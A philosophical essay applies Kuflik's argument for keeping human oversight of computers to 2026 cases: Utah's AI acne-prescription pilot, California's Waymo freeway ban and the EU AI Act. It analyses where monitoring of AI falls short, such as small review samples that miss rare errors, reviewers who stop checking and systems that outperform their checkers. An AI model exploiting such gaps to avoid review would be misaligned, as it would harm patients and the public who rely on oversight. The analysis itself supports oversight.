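In two notes to the 1999 paper, Kuflik wrote that he was following his 1984 essay, which argued against abdicating in favour of other people, and extending its argument to computers.

1. People who put a computer in charge of something are still answerable for what it does to others.
2. The computer can fail, and they cannot be certain that it won't.
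3. If they were competent to judge that it should have the job, they are normally competent to judge whether it should keep it.
4. So they ought to go on judging, and to take the job away if it endangers people.

The premise about answering to others also applies easily to delegating to computers. A hospital's patients have a right not to be burned by radiation, whether a person or a computer controls it. Feinberg thought superior orders did not excuse atrocities, and following a computer's instructions is hardly a better excuse.

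Fallibility is a greater concern with computers than with slave masters. A master may order a murder because he wants someone dead, while the computers Kuflik discussed endanger people by malfunctioning or by following bad specifications, but in both cases someone has to notice that something is wrong.

The premise about competence is the weakest. Being able to judge something does not by itself make a person responsible for judging it. A retired pilot travelling as a passenger may be able to assess the autopilot, but the airline is responsible for doing so because it chose the autopilot and answers to the passengers. The premise about competence therefore depends on the premise about answerability.

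People can also lose the competence to oversee a machine. Suppose a hospital tests a radiation machine by comparing its doses with calculations done by hand, and twenty years later nobody there can do the calculations. Kuflik made an exception for people whose faculties have declined so far that they are no longer responsible. This fits a remark in the 1984 paper, quoted in Barnett's *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights* (1986), that one person can legitimately be under another's guardianship even though autonomy is inalienable. But the hospital's staff have not declined in this way, and if losing the skill excused them, people could escape the duty to oversee a machine by relying on it for long enough. Kuflik's warning about engineers who lose their feel for structures suggests that the duty includes keeping enough skill to review the machine.

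The point about void contracts does not apply to computers, because nobody owes a computer a promise. A hospital might promise the manufacturer never to switch the machine off, and the 1984 argument would still apply to that promise, since the hospital has no right to sign away its patients' safety. Otherwise the argument depends on the point about responsibility alone. Kuflik apparently already considered that point the more important one. In another passage that Barnett quotes, he wrote that what is wrong with an agreement to abdicate has more to do with "the impropriety of autonomy-abdication itself" than with any general rule against promising what one knows one cannot deliver.

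When Kuflik wrote that people "cannot reasonably relinquish" oversight, he meant that they ought not to. They can still relinquish it in fact, by never looking at the records or by building a machine that nobody can stop. Telling people to review such a machine is useless once it is built, so the duty has to apply earlier, when they decide whether to build it.

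## How far does the argument support human oversight of AI?

Kuflik wrote about autopilots and expert systems. The applications below extend the argument of his two papers to the AI of 2026 and are not his own views.

In practice, the background oversight that he thought people must always keep has three requirements:

1. Someone actually reviews how the system is performing.
2. The reviewer can tell good performance from bad.
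3. People can withdraw the system's authority in practice, and not only on paper.

Any of these can fail on its own. A hospital might file monthly error reports on its radiation machine without anyone reading them. The staff might read the reports but no longer know how to check the doses. Or they might see the danger but have forty patients booked for Monday and no other machine.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

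Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 Utah approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions under physician oversight. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces. The system can prescribe only pre-approved treatments that go on the skin, and it must block or refer some patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

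Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The stages below follow the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
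| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a reported side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes shorter intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To advance a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

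The first stage is stricter than Kuflik requires, since a physician can stop any prescription. The later stages rely on background oversight. In a letter to the state about its AI pilots, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to this kind of design because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". Kuflik accepted episodic review, and that seems right for acne cream. A patient who gets the wrong cream will probably have bad skin for a few more weeks, and she can message a physician at any time.

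Who does the reviewing matters more. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring. Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. He may be scrupulous, but Nolla cannot advance unless its physicians agree with its product. The state says it checks the key figures itself and that outside auditors examine the system's decisions. The state had a similar problem with an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data for the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the state has since started an independent review.

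Physicians can tell a good acne prescription from a bad one when they see it, but in the third stage they may not see nine out of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the system's decisions are wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 18% for a sample of 20 and 63% for a sample of 100. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, ten will be wrong, and a 10% sample will catch one of the ten on average.

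Sampling is much better at detecting a system that has deteriorated, so this problem is less serious than it sounds. If the error rate rose to 10%, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 88% of the time. The duty Kuflik describes is to notice that sort of change, not to catch every mistake.

Rare but serious harms are harder to detect. If one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients, so a clean record in the second stage would be weak evidence against a risk of that size. The rule that physicians must review every reported side effect helps a lot because it doesn't depend on luck. But it won't catch a mistake that the patient also misses, such as a small skin cancer that the system classifies as a pimple.

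The 95% standard is also hard to interpret. Legion Health, another company in Utah's programme, renews existing prescriptions and must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's standard is looser, even though the state thinks that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one. The looser standard may be reasonable, because two competent doctors can choose different creams for the same face, so some disagreements are not errors. But the agreement rate alone does not show how many of the disagreements were mistakes.

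Utah has done best on the third requirement. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The agreement also expires after twelve months.

People who have the power to stop a pilot must still decide when to use it. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned about only after it had begun. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight. The pilot continued, though the state has tightened the conditions for advancing and taken two drugs off the list. This does not show that the state neglected its duty, since Kuflik did not think people must revoke a machine's authority whenever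 an expert asks them to. But they must take the expert's reasons seriously, and it helps if the expert hears about the machine before it starts work.

### Waymo on the freeway

California has gone further and withdrawn some of an AI system's authority. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the cars had kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries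 or collisions.

The department did not have to show that Waymo's cars drove worse than people do, just as Kuflik's pilot does not have to be better than the autopilot overall before steering away from the mountain. The officials also did not need to know how to build a driverless car, because a car in a closed lane is obviously in the wrong place.

The case was easy in other ways too. A driver filmed the Waymo trying to pass the officers, and the video spread on social media. When an AI system wrongly turns down a loan application, the public doesn't see the mistake, so a regulator has to look for it. The ban also caused fairly little inconvenience, because people who want to use the freeway can drive themselves or hire a human driver. Waymo even paused its freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After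 A Series Of Incidents*. The California ban lasts until the company corrects the problems, so the state will have to judge the cars again before it lets them back on the freeway.

### European and British demands for control

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. As adopted in 2024, the Act required most high-risk systems to comply by August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying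 this deadline until as late as December 2027.

Article 14 is stricter than Kuflik's argument because it generally requires that overseers be able to override the system. Suppose a company finds that its recruiters make hiring less fair whenever they overrule its screening program. Kuflik would let the company take away the recruiters' override as long as it kept checking the results, but Article 14 would make that difficult.

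In other respects, the Act's oversight provision requires less than Kuflik does. It applies only to high-risk systems, whereas his duty covers anything that people put in charge of matters affecting others. It also focuses on overseeing a system in use and does not itself require the company to reconsider every year whether to keep using it, although other parts of the Act require monitoring. A recruiter could reject the program's bad suggestions one at a time for years without anyone asking why there were so many.

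In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. If "control" means being able to step in at any moment, Burnham was asking for much more than Kuflik does. If it means being able to review AI systems and end their role, Kuflik would agree, at least while the systems are fallible. "Always" is still stronger than his argument supports, because he was much less sure what people should do about a machine that never went wrong. In one way Burnham asked for less than Kuflik does, since governments could all accept the principle without anyone reviewing a particular system.

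### When the system is better than its reviewers

Some AI systems will become better at their jobs than anyone who could check them, and agreement with human experts will then be a misleading test. Suppose an AI system chooses the right treatment 99% of the time, physicians do so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in about 94% of cases and they will rarely make the same mistake, so they will agree about 94% of the time. The AI system would fail a test that required 95% agreement because it is better than the physicians, while a system that copied all of their mistakes would get a perfect score.

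The best reply is that people can judge results without being able to produce them. For about seventy years, doctors prescribed aspirin and could tell that it relieved pain, though no one had explained how it worked. Someone who cannot beat a chess program can still see that it won. Reviewers of a medical AI could follow its patients for several months and compare them with similar patients treated by doctors, instead of asking whether a doctor would have prescribed the same thing.

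Judging a system by its results works less well if the results take decades to appear, or if people disagree about what a good result is. A program that advises judges on sentencing might reduce reoffending by recommending very long sentences, but reviewers could not tell from crime figures whether those sentences were just. They could ask a second AI system to check the first, but they would need some reason to trust the second, just as a man with delusions who asks his brother when to stop trusting his doctor needs some reason to trust his brother. The reviewers might have such a reason if the second system reliably found errors they had planted.

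Kuflik's argument implies that if nobody can find a way to tell whether a system is failing, people should not put it in charge of anything that could seriously hurt others. A hospital that followed this rule might refuse to use an excellent system, and people might die as a result. But the hospital would not know that the system was excellent, and it would have to answer to the patients if the system turned out not to be.

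### Blame without control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do, so when a machine causes harm, nobody seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed. Appointing a human overseer to fill this gap may only provide someone to blame.

Overseers may also stop feeling responsible. The engineer Mary Cummings described how a computer can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their decisions. A physician who has approved eighty sensible prescriptions may feel that the computer is deciding and she is only clicking. She may then approve the next one without checking it properly, although it is legally her decision.

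In Utah's pilot, every prescription goes out under the licence of a human physician, called the prescriber of record. The Utah Office of AI Policy presents this as a way to ensure that responsibility lies with the correct party. Suppose the pilot reaches its third stage and a prescription that no physician looked at harms a patient. It would be unfair to blame the prescriber of record as if she had written it herself. She might deserve blame for agreeing to have only a 10% sample reviewed, if she had a say and good reason to think the sample was too small.

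On Kuflik's argument, the duty to oversee a machine falls on those who put it in charge and can remove it, which here means the company and the state. Utah's agreement partly reflects this, because it forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm the system's outputs cause. An employee who can neither change the sample nor stop the system does not have background oversight, whatever her job title, so the argument does not require people to blame her. She should still speak up if she notices something wrong.

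An AI system may harm a patient even when everyone reviewed it properly. There may then be nobody to blame, but the patient can still be owed an explanation and compensation. Utah requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, so compensation need not depend on finding a careless physician.

The moral buffer needs a different remedy. A company could test whether its physicians catch errors by adding some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue. A physician who knows that some of the eighty were planted has a reason to read them all.

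### Dependence that nobody chose

Suppose Utah's pilot goes well and the state makes it permanent. Patients in a rural county prefer paying $4.99 a month to driving two hours to a dermatologist. When the county's last dermatologist retires, nobody replaces her, because there is too little work. Ten years later, someone discovers a serious fault in the system. The state still has the legal power to shut it down, but doing so would leave the county with no dermatology care.

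Nobody in this story signed anything like a slavery contract, so there is no agreement that would be void under Kuflik's 1984 argument. It is also hard to find anyone who abdicated their autonomy. The patients made sensible choices about their skin, and the dermatologist was entitled to retire. The county came to depend on the system through many individually reasonable decisions.

His argument still applies to the people who keep the system in charge. If they must be able to withdraw its authority, they have to notice when that is becoming impossible, and acting is much easier while the county still has a dermatologist. Utah's rules give officials regular occasions to check. A pilot can run for at most twelve months, and the state may grant up to two extensions of twelve months each. Each time, officials could ask how patients would get treatment if the system stopped working tomorrow. If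 patients would have no way to get it, the state might pay a dermatologist to visit once a month, even though the AI system would be cheaper.

Utah could withdraw authority from one AI system without going back to human doctors. It could move patients to another company's system, as long as one existed and the patients could take their records with them. A town can likewise replace a bad electricity company without giving up electricity. Switching would not help if the systems had all learned from the same photographs and all missed the same cancers. The state would then need enough dermatologists to discover the fault and to treat patients until somebody fixed it.
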